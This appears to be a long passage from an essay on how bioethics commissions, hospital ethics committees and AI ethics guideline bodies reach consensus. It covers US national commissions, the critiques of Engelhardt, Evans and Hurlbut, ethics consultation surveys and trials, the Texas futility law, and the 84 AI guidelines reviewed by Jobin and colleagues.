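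By 2009 the Council had many new members, and Elizabeth Blackburn, a biologist who had argued strongly for the research, had not been reappointed. That year ten members publicly objected to President Obama's looser policy on funding stem cell research, according to BioEdge. The Council disbanded in June.

### The commission of 2009 to 2017

Obama replaced the Council in November 2009 with the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, which had up to thirteen members. Amy Gutmann, a political philosopher and president of the University of Pennsylvania, chaired it. Obama wanted practical policy advice, and Gutmann had written for years about how citizens who disagree can deliberate together.

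The members agreed in their reports on subjects such as synthetic biology, genetic privacy and Ebola. They also investigated experiments in Guatemala in the 1940s, which could be condemned without any ethical theory because US government researchers had deliberately exposed prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients to sexually transmitted diseases.

Their 2013 report on children was a harder test, because it dealt with almost the same case that had nearly deadlocked the National Commission. Officials wanted to know whether to test an anthrax vaccine on healthy children before an attack. The members concluded that researchers should generally do so only if the risk was minimal. They recommended testing young adults first, then the oldest teenagers, and moving to younger children only if the results were reassuring. If researchers could not reduce the risk to minimal, a national review could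 approve at most a minor increase over minimal risk.

The members thus agreed on a limit for cases that went to national review, where their predecessors had set none. It helped that there was no epidemic, so waiting seemed to do little harm, and that they could build on the vocabulary and rules the National Commission had left.

They never issued a report on the moral status of the embryo, so their record gives little evidence of whether they could have agreed on it.

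### Does agreement fail when the embryo is the question?

The table compares the bodies by what their members agreed on. "Verdict" means the recommendation, and "reasons" means the main argument for it.

| Body and date | Members | Question | Verdict | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Advisory Board, 1979 | 13 | Is IVF research acceptable? | Agreed, with conditions | Agreed roughly, on "profound respect" |
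| President's Commission, 1981 | 11 | When is a person dead? | Agreed | Mostly agreed, but later members replaced the reason |
| President's Commission, 1983 | 11 | May patients refuse life-sustaining treatment? | Agreed | Agreed |
| President's Commission, 1983 | 11 | What care does society owe people? | Agreed on a general obligation | Left open whether there is a right |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, 1988–89 | 14 | None completed | None | None |
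| Human Embryo Research Panel, 1994 | 19 | May the government fund research on leftover embryos? | Agreed | Agreed roughly |
| Human Embryo Research Panel, 1994 | 19 | May scientists create embryos for research? | Split | Split |
| NBAC, 1997 | 18 | May anyone clone a child? | Agreed, for now | Agreed on safety only |
| President's Council, 2002 | 17 voting | May anyone clone a child? | Agreed | Varied |
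| President's Council, 2002 | 17 voting | May scientists clone embryos for research? | Split 10 to 7 | Split, even within the majority |
| Presidential Commission, 2009–17 | Up to 13 | Several, none on the embryo's status | Agreed | Mostly agreed |

Panels have agreed even when the embryo's moral status mattered. The Ethics Advisory Board's members agreed on IVF research, and the 1994 panel's members agreed on research using leftover embryos. Both groups gave the embryo a status between that of a thing and that of a person. But no member of either panel opposed all such research on principle. On the Council, seven of seventeen members wanted to ban research cloning, most of them because they thought it wrong to create embryos in order to destroy them.

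Questions about moral status do not always divide people. The President's Commission agreed on when a patient on a ventilator is dead, which meant deciding when a human body stops being a living person. By 1981 doctors had used brain-based tests for more than a decade, and many families had accepted them. The members also did not have to choose between a patient's life and another person's freedom, as people feel they must over abortion.

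Commissions split most often over *creating* embryos for research. King objected to it in 1994, Krauthammer and Dresser had doubts about it in 2002, and four members of the Warnock committee had opposed it in 1984. None of them thought an embryo had all the rights of a child, so the question divided people who held the middle view from one another as well as from people who held George's view. NBAC avoided the split in its 1999 report on stem cells by recommending federal money for research on leftover embryos but not, at that point, on embryos made for the purpose.

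A mixed panel is therefore likely to split when it has to allow or forbid destroying embryos and some members believe that doing so is always wrong. The same people can agree about a later step, such as placing a cloned embryo in a uterus. Three of the bodies in the table fit this pattern and none contradicts it, though with so few cases it could be a coincidence.

### No national commission in 2026

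The United States has no national bioethics commission in 2026. Gutmann's commission ended in January 2017, and no president has appointed a successor.

In 2020 the Trump administration appointed an ethics board to review individual grant proposals that used fetal tissue from abortions. Its members met once and advised against funding 13 of the 14 proposals. The 1988 panel had accepted such research, but it was judging a general policy under agreed safeguards, while the 2020 board judged particular studies and many of its members had already publicly opposed the research.

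## Objections that commission consensus is thin, elite or manufactured

A cynic would conclude from the 2020 fetal tissue board that whoever appoints a commission's members decides its verdict. Critics have also said that commissioners agree on too little for it to matter, and that they agree because they come from the same few professions. These objections are separate, since a panel of professors only could honestly reach substantial agreement, and a panel of people from many backgrounds could agree on nothing but platitudes.

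### Moral strangers

H. Tristram Engelhardt, a philosopher and physician who taught in Texas, thought bioethicists had mostly imagined their consensus. He called people *moral strangers* if they share too few moral premises to settle a dispute by argument and recognize no common authority that could settle it for them. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. An argument can settle a moral dispute only if both sides accept its starting points.
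2. People from different moral communities rank basic goods, such as liberty, equality and safety, in different orders.
3. No neutral argument can show which order is right, because it would have to assume an order to get started.
4. So if moral strangers seem to agree on a detailed morality, someone has slipped in a ranking that the others never accepted.

Engelhardt thought moral strangers could still cooperate by asking one another's permission, but permission supports few rules beyond a ban on using people without their consent.

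"Bioethicists claim a consensus, but in fact there is only disarray," H. Tristram Engelhardt said, according to Reason's *Uncommon Morality*. As evidence, he cited the number of subjects on which people of good will disagree, including abortion, cloning, organ sales and genetic changes that children would inherit. In his introduction to *Global Bioethics*, he called the moral diversity behind such disputes intractable.

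The National Commission's record partly fits Engelhardt's view that moral strangers can rely only on permission to settle disputes. Its members struggled most over children and fetuses, who cannot give permission. But prisoners can, and the members still demanded better conditions before they would allow drug tests in prisons. Some of this was bargaining, but members on both sides cared whether the offer to the prisoners was fair, so they had more in common than Engelhardt's view allows.

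In *Making Sense of Consensus*, Moreno (2002) replied to Engelhardt that bioethicists did not need a common secular morality. He thought they had succeeded because they stayed close to cases and policies and rarely went beyond middle-level principles. Engelhardt's list also leaves out the questions on which people came to agree, such as whether a patient may refuse a ventilator.

According to *Moral Consensus in Bioethics*, the introduction to a 2002 collection of papers, the philosopher Griffin Trotter thought people from different communities share important values, but not enough for a robust consensus on contentious questions. He preferred open compromise. Moreno doubted that compromise could last without some underlying agreement on substance, citing the American compromises over slavery, which ended in war.

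Trotter's position seems closest to the commissions' experience, since the same people can be moral strangers about embryos but not about prisoners. Engelhardt's second premise is true, but differences in how people rank goods matter only when a case forces them to choose between those goods.

### From ends to means

In his work on human genetic engineering, the sociologist John Evans made another charge of thinness, arguing that public bioethics had narrowed from a debate about ends to a debate about means.

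Evans distinguished "thick" debate, in which people argue about ends and means together, from "thin" debate, in which they take the ends for granted and look for the most effective means. If doctors could make children taller by changing their genes, people in a thin debate would ask whether the treatment works, whether it is safe and whether the parents have consented. In a thick debate, they would also ask whether parents should want to choose a child's height at all.

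In *Playing God?* (2002), Evans systematically analyzed writing on human genetic engineering from 1958 to 1995. He divided the literature into four periods with roughly equal numbers of publications and used citation patterns to trace alliances among the scientists, theologians and others who took part in the debate. He also studied texts and interviews from two commissions that had written on the subject, one from the government and one from the United Methodist Church. His preliminary findings were that theology had declined, as had secular arguments that some acts are wrong whatever their results.

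In Evans's account, scientists in the 1950s and 1960s talked openly about improving the human species, and theologians challenged their right to decide what counts as an improvement. The scientists then claimed only to want to relieve suffering. Because legislators were considering limits on their research, the scientists also proposed advisory commissions. Lammers (2002) explains in *Squelching moral debate* that these commissions would lack the regulatory powers the scientists feared. Bioethicists joined the commissions and worked from a few fixed ends: autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Meilaender, who served on the President's Council, wrote in *On Bioethics in Public* (The New Atlantis) that almost anyone could have noticed the shift from debating ends to debating means. Evans's work was forceful because it gave evidence that the shift was deliberate and not simply the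 result of a more diverse society.

Evans blamed the National Commission in particular for writing thin argument into public law. One federal rule that supports his claim directs review boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results, such as effects on public policy, among the risks they weigh. A board reviewing the height treatment would therefore consider the dangers to the children in the study, but not what the treatment might do to short people in general.

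Evans's method has two weak points. Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, objected that Evans did not count anyone who argued about ultimate ends as a bioethicist. That excluded Ramsey, Kass and Annas, whom most bioethicists would regard as colleagues. If the label "bioethicist" depends on the style of argument, the finding that bioethicists argue thinly is partly true by definition. Ritola, in a review of *Playing God?*, found the distinction between thin and thick debate unstable, because Evans treated autonomy and justice as fixed ends of the thin debate but also tied them to the kind of reasoning he called thick.

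Citations are also better evidence of who influenced whom than of why. Theologians could have lost influence because scientists outmaneuvered them, or because fewer of them kept writing about genetics. Support for the claim about motive has to come from Evans's interviews and documents.

The National Commission's members sometimes argued about ends. Cooke, Turtle and the majority all published views on whether anyone may use a child for other people's benefit, which is not a technical question. But the members mostly took the value of research for granted.

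Wolpe thought this was right. He wrote that people in a democracy discuss ultimate ends in newspapers, in pulpits and around watercoolers, and that public commissions are probably better off leaving such matters to them. Brock argued for this restraint because the government imposes its rules on everyone, and so should defend them with reasons that people of other faiths and philosophies could accept. A commission on euthanasia would have to explain when killing is wrong, but it would not need a complete moral theory, or even a view about war. In *Public Reason, Bioethics, and Public Policy*, Fleck defends a similar position and leaves questions that shared reasons cannot settle to democratic deliberation.

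Relying on thin shared reasons works well for most research rules, because people who disagree about the purpose of human life can still agree that researchers must tell subjects about the risks. It works badly for embryo research. If the law permits that research because the commission's members found no shared reason to ban it, someone who believes that embryos are people has lost, so the result is not neutral even though the reasons are thin.

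### Who the members were

Congress reserved seats on the National Commission for researchers but none for people who had been research subjects. Critics who call commission consensus elite argue that people with careers in universities, medicine and law tend to share an outlook, including confidence in research, before they meet, so their agreement may reflect their professions more than the merits of the question.

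This charge is easy to make against a group that met in Appleton, Wisconsin, in 1988 to write guidelines for stopping medical treatment. Its 33 members came from ten countries, and all were physicians, bioethicists or medical economists. They agreed on everything except two details and called the result "The Appleton Consensus". Benjamin asked whether they had given enough weight to the views of nurses and patients, and concluded that the group fell short even if it had considered every reasonable position.

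In his oral history for HHS, Beauchamp himself asked whether the system that reviews research favors the interests of scientists, and answered "undoubtedly, yes". Researchers evaluate other researchers' plans, with few outsiders and few people trained in ethics. He thought this matters even when reviewers act in good faith, because the considerations important to scientists become magnified and the ethical ones shrink. He thought the problem was most extreme in the review of animal experiments.

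Beauchamp was talking about the review system, not the Commission, but the Commission left its vaguest terms for review boards to interpret. A board made up mostly of researchers may well find that an extra spinal tap is only a "minor" increase in risk.

The prison report is the best evidence against the charge that commissioners simply served science. Researchers held nearly half the seats, yet the Commission recommended conditions that would have stopped most of the drug companies' testing on prisoners.

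The Commission also went against the stated wishes of the prisoners it had interviewed. It may have been right to doubt how freely they chose, but professionals can share a protective outlook as easily as a scientific one, and may then agree to protect people from something those people want. Beauchamp never favored the prisoner report and still disliked it in 2004.

The President's Commission faced a similar complaint for saying that society had an obligation to provide health care, rather than that people had a right to it. Ronald Bayer, whom Benjamin quotes, thought this took away the strongest political language available to people with poor care. People can demand a right without waiting for the powerful to choose to recognize an obligation. If uninsured patients had made up half the commission, they might well have rejected that wording.

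A committee with broader membership can still agree. The transplant committee on which Benjamin served included patients, nurses and clergy, and it agreed on its main principles.

### Agendas, definitions and drafts

Members can sincerely agree because of how someone else framed the question. Annas thought the favorable verdict on psychosurgery depended on a definition, and the National Commission's staff chose much of the wording that members with different views accepted. If a different agenda, definition or draft would have led the same members to another result, their agreement is weak evidence of their views on the subject.

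J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, examined American debates over embryo research in *Experiments in Democracy* (2017). He argues that the official bodies involved tried to rely on public reason, meaning reasons that citizens of any religion could accept, and that scientific authority played a large part in deciding which reasons qualified.

A panel might learn from biologists that an early embryo can still split into twins, and conclude that it is not yet an individual. That conclusion is philosophical. If the panel presents it as science, people who think the embryo is already an individual will appear to be making a religious claim or a factual mistake, and will lose the argument without getting an answer.

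The 1994 Human Embryo Research Panel shows why the charge is plausible. Its members could not discuss conditions for research on early embryos until they had decided that an early embryo was not a full human subject. Nobody on the panel opposed all such research. Thirty-two members of Congress complained about its composition, and opponents sued to stop it from meeting. After the panel reported, its chairman warned a National Institutes of Health committee that an "extremely high level of public ignorance" about reproduction "invites exploitation" by people with moral objections to the research, according to The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates*.

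He may have been right that most people knew little about embryos. But ignorance does not explain the objections of someone like Robert George, who knew the embryology and drew the opposite conclusion from it.

Defenders of commissions can point out that members publish their reasons and dissents. Annas could attack the psychosurgery report in detail because the Commission had printed its definition and its data, and King, one of the 1994 panel's own chairs, published a partial dissent. Defenders can also point out that staff do not always get their way. The President's Commission's staff wanted to say that people have a right to health care, but most of the members and the executive director did not.

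Publishing dissents does not help much with Hurlbut's objection, though, because a view that no member holds will not appear in a dissent. In *Three Ways to Politicize Bioethics*, the political theorist Mark Brown is skeptical of moral consensus and thinks government bioethics councils should help the public challenge decisions. He draws on the republican tradition in political thought, which seeks to prevent domination by making it easier for citizens to contest what their government does. The President's Council of 2001 went part of the way, since its instructions freed it from having to find consensus, but a president still chose its members.

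Engelhardt sometimes pressed the charge much further and compared his argument with Marx's claim that a society's ruling ideas express its dominant material interests. Moreno answered that this was too strong, because if history fixes everyone's ideas, Engelhardt could not have stepped outside them to criticize the idea of autonomy. Moreno was also more confident than Engelhardt that people could catch political agendas disguised as moral inquiry. His answer defeats the general theory but leaves open whether a particular panel's sponsors arranged its agreement.

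### Does agreement have moral authority?

Benjamin distinguishes whether consensus makes people more likely to accept a recommendation from whether it gives them a better moral reason to accept it. Morris Abram, who chaired the President's Commission, and the lawyer Susan Wolf defended near-unanimity on the first ground. They argued that a court can enforce a divided decision, but a commission can only persuade, and members who disagree "simply voice possible arguments".

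A commission's effort to persuade can make its report less clear. The philosopher Baruch Brody thought the President's Commission should have set out several theories of justice, explained what each implied for health care, and asked the country to choose. Its agreed statement hid Americans' disagreement about what a fair distribution would be.

On the second ground, Benjamin makes a modest claim. He thinks agreement carries moral weight if the members:

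- have access to all the relevant expertise;
- consider every reasonable position fairly;
- prevent any person or faction from dominating;
- and reach the agreement without pressure.

Anyone who rejects such a recommendation as public policy then has to show what is wrong with it. Compromises and votes can also qualify if everyone agrees that a decision made this way is better than none.

This authority covers only what the rules should be, so a citizen can accept the 14-day limit on embryo research as a fair rule for a divided country and still think the research is wrong. It also depends on the conditions being met, so it is weaker if the consensus is thin, elite or manufactured. Engelhardt would add that deciding which positions are "reasonable" already requires a moral view.

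### Does agreement point to the truth?

Gaffney objects that Jonsen and Toulmin never showed the Commission's verdicts to be correct. This objection still needs an answer, and one possible answer is that people with opposed theories are unlikely to agree on a mistake.

Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time, yes and no are equally likely to be right, and the advisers' mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 0.343, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3³, or 0.027. If they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.343 divided by 0.370, about 93 percent. But if all three had the same teacher and always make the same mistakes, their agreement is no better evidence than one adviser's opinion, and the chance stays at 70 percent.

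Agreement among people with rival theories is therefore better evidence, provided their theories make their mistakes more independent. For eleven fully independent advisers, the same calculation gives odds of more than 11,000 to 1 that a unanimous verdict is right. The National Commission doesn't warrant that much confidence, because its members lived in the same country, read the same staff papers and talked to one another for years. The calculation also assumes that each adviser is right more often than not. If most moral theories tend to give wrong answers on some subject, agreement among them is evidence against the verdict.

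Toulmin's own account makes this argument harder to use. If the members found their principles only after reaching their verdicts, the principles did not produce the verdicts, and differences among the principles add little support for them. The evidence would then have to come from the members' individual judgments of the cases, which were less independent because the members shared a culture and had long discussions. If the principles did produce the verdicts, the agreement is more impressive, but Toulmin was wrong about how the members reached it.

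The Supreme Court's decision in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) shows how a shared culture can lead people who otherwise disagree to make the same mistake. Eight justices, including the progressive Louis Brandeis and the conservative William Howard Taft, let Virginia sterilize a young woman whom the state called feeble-minded. Only Pierce Butler, the Court's one Catholic, dissented. He gave no reasons, but his dissent suggests why it helps to include someone from a tradition the others do not share. Brock likewise argues that when a commission's members are diverse, one of them is more likely to think of an objection the others have missed.

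Agreement among rival theories can also support a verdict even if people did not reach their judgments independently. Suppose one of utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and natural law is true, but nobody knows which, and all three approve a vaccine study whose worst likely effect is a sore arm. The study is then permissible whichever theory is true. This holds only if each theory does support the verdict and the true theory is on the list. Ramsey would have rejected the study, and none of the eleven commissioners defended his view in print. Their agreement that such research may go ahead therefore does not guard against the possibility that Ramsey was right.

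## Hospital ethics committees as continuing judges of cases

Bioethics commissioners write rules for kinds of cases, publish them and disband, while members of a hospital ethics committee may serve for years and mostly consider one patient at a time. These committees are therefore a good place to check whether people with rival theories agree more easily about cases than about reasons.

A *hospital ethics committee* is a standing group, usually of doctors, nurses, social workers, chaplains and others, that advises on moral questions in patient care. An *ethics consultation* is the help it gives in a particular case, through the whole committee, a small team or a single consultant. The committees spread from the 1970s. According to American Medical News (2008), the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, cemented the committees' role in 1992 by requiring every hospital to have some way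 to address ethical concerns.

### From request to recommendation

Suppose a 78-year-old retired bus driver is still unconscious and on a ventilator sixteen days after a massive stroke. His doctors think he will almost certainly never recognize anyone again. They must soon either take him off the ventilator or cut an opening in his windpipe (a tracheostomy) so that he can stay on it. His daughter, who has legal authority to decide for him, wants everything done because she believes only God should end a life. His son thinks their father would hate being kept alive this way. The attending physician thinks the ventilator is only prolonging his death, and one of the nurses thinks they are hurting him for nothing.

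Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) found in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* that every active ethics consultation service they surveyed took requests from anyone involved in a case, including nurses, and that only 2.4 percent required the attending physician's permission first.

The consultant reads the chart, looks in on the patient and talks to each person separately. She learns that a doctor told the daughter her father was "stable", meaning his blood pressure, and that the daughter took this to mean he was recovering. Aliza Narva, who directs ethics at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, told HCPLive (2026) that consultations often reflect gaps in communication more than disagreement about ethics.

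The consultant then brings everyone together and asks what the father used to say about illness. The son remembers him coming home from visiting a friend in a nursing home and saying he never wanted to live like that. The daughter remembers it too, but she says he was a religious man who never gave up on anyone.

They settle on a plan for ten days. The staff will keep the ventilator on, treat any sign of pain, and hold off on the tracheostomy. On the tenth day a neurologist from outside the team will examine him, and they will all meet again. The daughter won't accept an order against restarting his heart, so the staff would still try to restart it if it stopped.

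Doctors call this a time-limited trial, and it has not required the family or staff to say when it is right to let someone die. The daughter accepts it because it leaves room for God to act, and the son accepts it because it sets a date. The physician thinks a second opinion may persuade the family, and the nurse cares most about the pain medicine.

If the neurologist finds no change on the tenth day, the son and the physician will want to stop. The daughter's reason didn't depend on the medical forecast, so she may ask for ten more days. The father's remark is a more promising basis for a lasting agreement, because both children think his wishes count, even if they disagree about what he wanted.

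The National Commission could leave a disputed study to a later panel, and the study would wait. When a hospital ethics committee postpones a decision about a ventilator, the patient stays on it, so the delay favors whoever wants to continue treatment. A committee also has to work fast. At the University of California, Irvine, the ethics team usually met the treating doctors within 24 hours of a request, according to *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults*.

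Most committees can only advise. The American Medical Association's *Ethics consultations* (2022) tells physicians who provide ethics consultations to act as "advisors and educators rather than decision makers", and asks doctors who reject a recommendation to explain why. Consultants also depend on those doctors to call them again. Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?* describes a consultant who thought of taking a dispute to the chief medical officer but worried that the attending physician would stop asking for help. Commissioners seldom depend in this way on the people they advise.

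### What the surveys and the trial found

Ellen Fox, a physician, has led two national surveys of ethics consultation. The first, which she published with two colleagues in 2007, used data from 1999 and 2000. The second, conducted in 2017 and 2018, again used a random sample of 600 general hospitals, of which 77 percent responded.

| | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with a consultation service | 81% | 86.3% |
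| Median number of cases per service in a year | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated cases nationwide in a year | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Consultants with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8% |
| Services that must notify the patient or family first | 59% | 25.3% |
| Services with a formal process for evaluating their work | 28% | 19.1% |
| Cases ending in a single best course of action | 46% | 46.3% |
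| Cases ending in a range of acceptable options | 41% | 49.6% |
| Cases ending in no specific recommendation | 13% | 4.1% |

Nearly all the growth was in hospitals with at least 400 beds. Services in the largest hospitals had a median of 32 cases a year, compared with one in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds. The person most involved in ethics at each hospital answered the survey and had some reason to make the service look good. Even so, only 70 percent said the service often or always talked one-on-one with patients or families, while 91 percent said it did so with clinical staff. This imbalance is a weakness in a service meant to give neutral advice when a family and a medical team disagree.

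The best evidence on the effects of ethics consultation is a randomized trial that Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published in 2003. They studied 551 intensive care patients at seven American hospitals, all in cases where people's values led them to disagree about treatment, and assigned 278 to ethics consultation and 273 to usual care. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which supported the trial, reports in *Ethics consultations can help resolve conflicts that may prolong unwanted or nonbeneficial ICU treatments* that the two groups had similar death rates, and that 87 percent of the doctors, nurses and patients or their representatives found consultations helpful.

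Nanavaty reports in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* that, among patients who died in the hospital, those in the consultation group had stayed an average of 8.66 days, compared with 11.62 in the other group. They had also spent 6.52 days on a ventilator, compared with 8.22. Tube feeding and fluids did not differ significantly between the groups.

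Since survival was the same in both groups, consultants probably did not shorten stays by talking families into giving up on people who would have recovered. But the researchers counted the extra days as nonbeneficial because the patients died, which nobody at the bedside could have known for certain in advance. The bus driver's daughter would also count three more days of life as a benefit. The trial is good evidence that consultation changes what happens, but weaker evidence that the changes are right.

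A few years later Howard Brody, a physician who directed a medical humanities institute in Texas, said, "If ethics committees were a drug, they would not be approved," according to Bioethics Today's *AJOB article at center of focus on hospital ethics consultation*.

### Would another consultant say the same?

In a study published in 1993, researchers gave seven written cases to 154 people, most of them ethics committee members, at an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation. Each case involved a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who was awake at times but showed no awareness. The cases differed in what the patient had asked for in an advance directive (written instructions about future care) and in what the family wanted.

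The respondents broadly agreed on only one of the seven cases. When the directive and the family both favored stopping life-prolonging treatment, 93 percent recommended stopping all of it. Their answers to the other six varied considerably. The family's wishes, legal limits, the use of scarce resources and whether they would want such treatment themselves all influenced them. The last influence is the most worrying, because a family cannot know its consultant's preferences in advance.

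The respondents answered alone, though, and discussion in a committee might correct some of this. Testing that would require giving the same case to many committees. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe 2017) describes exercises of this kind already run by England's research ethics committees, which do the work of IRBs. Several committees review the same project, and analysts compare the minutes. Hospital committees could do the same with a written case.

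Recent studies have mostly tested individual doctors, and the results depend heavily on the cases. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, gave five physicians 44 yes-or-no cases about patients' right to decide. The physicians agreed well, with a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But most doctors know the rule for one of the cases, which asked whether a surgeon could perform a non-emergency operation on a nine-year-old's broken elbow when only her teacher had come with her.

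Physicians disagree on harder cases. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measured their disagreement on a scale from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when they split evenly. The median case scored 0.855, equivalent to a split of about 72 to 28. Consistency alone is a poor test of a judge, because 11 of the 12 AI models in the same study typically gave the same answer to a case every time, whether or not the physicians were divided.

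Consultants also disagree about which authorities to use. *On What Grounds?* (2025) surveyed consultants and educators about the references they rely on. Turner, one of the researchers, told the reporter Stacey Kusterbeck that two of the most cited were professional societies' statements on potentially inappropriate treatment, and that the two define the term differently. A consultant could cite one to support continuing the bus driver's ventilator and the other to support stopping it.

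### Helping people agree or giving a verdict

Whether these differences are a fault depends on what a consultation is for. If the consultant's job is to help the people involved agree, two similar patients may rightly get different treatment because their families want different things. If her job is to say what is right, similar cases should get similar answers.

*The Failure of the Consult Model* draws on Fox's first survey to question the legitimacy of ethics consultation and argues that mediation should replace it. The survey found that in most hospitals the people who do consultations have no degree in the subject and learned the work from colleagues or alone, so it is fair to ask why a family should defer to them. The case for mediation resembles Engelhardt's view that moral strangers can still cooperate by permission.

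Frush and Curlin (2026) take the second view in *Who am I to Say?* They complain that consultants now set aside their own moral judgments and act as "proceduralists negotiating conflicts", and they want training programs to teach consultants to give directive counsel.

The bus driver's case shows the main weakness of mediation, which is that he is the only person who cannot take part. Suppose his son gets tired of arguing and his doctor wants to avoid a lawsuit, so everyone agrees to keep him on the ventilator indefinitely. The mediation has then succeeded, but nobody is considering his remark about the nursing home any more. Somebody has to speak for him, even if that prevents an agreement.

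A consultant can combine verdicts with facilitation by ruling some options out and helping people choose among the rest. Services do roughly this when they describe a range of acceptable options, as they did in about half of the cases in Fox's second survey. However, setting the range is itself a verdict, and people who want something outside it will see it as one. In Schneiderman's trial the consultants worked mostly as facilitators. They explained the issues in plain ethical terms and then, in AHRQ's words, "helped articulate consensus or disagreement". The trial's good results therefore support facilitation more directly than verdicts.

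### A committee with legal force

Under a 1999 Texas law, doctors may stop life-sustaining treatment that a family wants if the attending physician and an ethics or medical committee both judge it inappropriate and nobody finds another provider in time.

The best-known case is that of Tinslee Lewis, who was born prematurely with a rare heart defect in 2019 at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth. The Texas Tribune (2020) reported that her doctors said treatment was futile and increased her suffering, while her family fought to keep her on the ventilator. On October 30, 2019, the hospital's ethics committee decided unanimously to end treatment, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. A judge agreed with the hospital in January 2020, but in July an appeals court held that the procedure had not given her mother due process. Tinslee went home with a portable ventilator in April 2022.

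Her survival does not settle whether the committee was wrong about her suffering. But its unanimity was weak evidence that it was right if the members all relied on the same doctors' forecast.

The legislature rewrote the procedure in *H.B. No. 3162* (2023). A committee may no longer judge a patient's quality of life. To decide whether treatment is inappropriate, its members must consider whether the treatment:

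- will prolong dying or hasten death;
- will cause severe, irremediable and measurable physical pain that its benefit does not outweigh;
- will seriously worsen other life-threatening problems, again without enough benefit;
- fits the prevailing standard of care;
- goes against the patient's clearly documented wishes.

Under this law, the people around the bus driver could not all use their own reasons. The son's memory of a remark is not a documented wish. The nurse would need evidence of measurable pain. The doctors' point that he will never recognize anyone looks like the quality-of-life judgment the law forbids, so they would have to argue that the ventilator only prolongs his dying. Committee members could still vote for different theoretical reasons, but they would have to give the family a written explanation.

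The daughter would get seven days' notice of the meeting and could bring a lawyer or her own doctor. She and the treating physicians would leave while the committee deliberated. If the committee sided with the physicians, the ventilator would stay on for 25 more days while the staff looked for another hospital. If a hospital said it would be more likely to accept him with a tracheostomy, his doctors would generally have to do the operation before the 25 days began. A judge could extend the period only after finding a reasonable expectation that a willing provider would be located with more time.

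The old law had allowed 48 hours' notice and ten days. The Texas Medical Association's *'Fighting Our Best'* describes how doctors, patient advocates and Texas Right to Life, which had backed Tinslee's family, worked out the changes in a dozen meetings of three to five hours each. The groups disagreed about when treatment becomes futile but did not need to agree, because they were negotiating about notice, time and what a committee may consider.

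Hospitals seem to use the procedure rarely. Lunsford (2014), of the Texas Hospital Association, reported that the association's surveys found one use in 2010 and 21 in 2011. An increase that large may be due more to who answered the surveys than to a change in use. The new law requires hospitals to report each review to the state. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) recorded no reviews in the last four months of 2023, but hospitals have 180 days to report, so this is weak evidence of how many took place.

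### Do committees build up precedents?

Hospital ethics committees keep records that they could use for casuistry. In Fox's second survey, ethics consultation services kept their own records of 91 percent of cases, and detailed records of 65 percent. But a typical service handles three cases a year, so it would need a decade to collect thirty, and few of those would be much alike. Other hospitals rarely see these records. Even in Texas, the state's annual reports contain only aggregate figures and are not allowed to identify any patient or hospital.

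A few programs share more. Medical Ethics Advisor's *Ethics Consult Trends Reveal the Best Targets for Education* (2025) describes one that takes non-urgent questions from anyone at its hospital or medical school and shares the answers without names. These answers could give colleagues a common set of examples, though they need examples most in urgent and bitter cases.

For now, committees mostly borrow their paradigm cases. The consultants in Schneiderman's trial relied on hospital policy, statutes, court decisions and published consensus statements. Courts and professional bodies have settled some questions, such as whether a competent adult may refuse a ventilator, and committee members can start from agreement on those. On other questions, they largely decide each case afresh, relying on what they remember of earlier patients.

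Turning cases into a rule can be as hard for a committee as for a commission. Benjamin recounts how one hospital's committee tried to write a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse them on religious grounds. The members disagreed about pregnant women. Some thought a pregnant Witness had the same right to refuse as any other adult, while some physicians could not in good conscience let her refuse a lifesaving transfusion when there was a fetus to consider. After two years and many changes of mind, the committee gave up on a rule, described the competing principles and left each decision to the patient and her doctor, so two Witnesses in the same position could get different answers depending on which doctor was on duty.

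## AI ethics bodies that agreed on principles but not on cases

Unlike a hospital ethics committee, most of the groups that wrote principles for artificial intelligence (AI) in the late 2010s had no pending case to advise on. They agreed on words such as "fairness" and "transparency" but reached hardly any verdicts on cases, roughly the reverse of what Toulmin reported about the National Commission.

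An AI ethics body can easily agree on principles without agreeing on cases. Suppose a committee splits over whether police may scan the faces of a crowd. Its members can still all sign a statement about respecting privacy, because each expects to interpret it differently. The disagreement becomes visible only if someone makes them apply the statement.

### Shared headings in 84 guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of principles or guidelines for AI, most of them published after 2016. Companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

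The writers disagreed about what each principle required. Among those who called for transparency, some wanted developers to disclose source code, others how they used data, and others what a system could not do. Data protection offices and nonprofit groups tended to propose audits, while companies tended to propose technical fixes. Some writers thought an AI system could be accountable, while others insisted that only people could be.

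The reviewers also chose the headings. They counted a document under justice if it used any of a long list of terms, including "consistency", "diversity" and "redress", so some of the convergence comes from how they sorted the documents. The 84 groups also had not deliberated together, so the resemblance between their documents is weaker than agreement.

People who agree on a principle such as fairness can still disagree about how to apply it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a driving job, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women have the required license. Screening software that passes every licensed applicant and no one else treats equally qualified people alike, but it passes men at twice the rate of women. Software that passes men and women at the same rate has to reject some licensed men or accept some unlicensed women. An employer could defend either program as fair.

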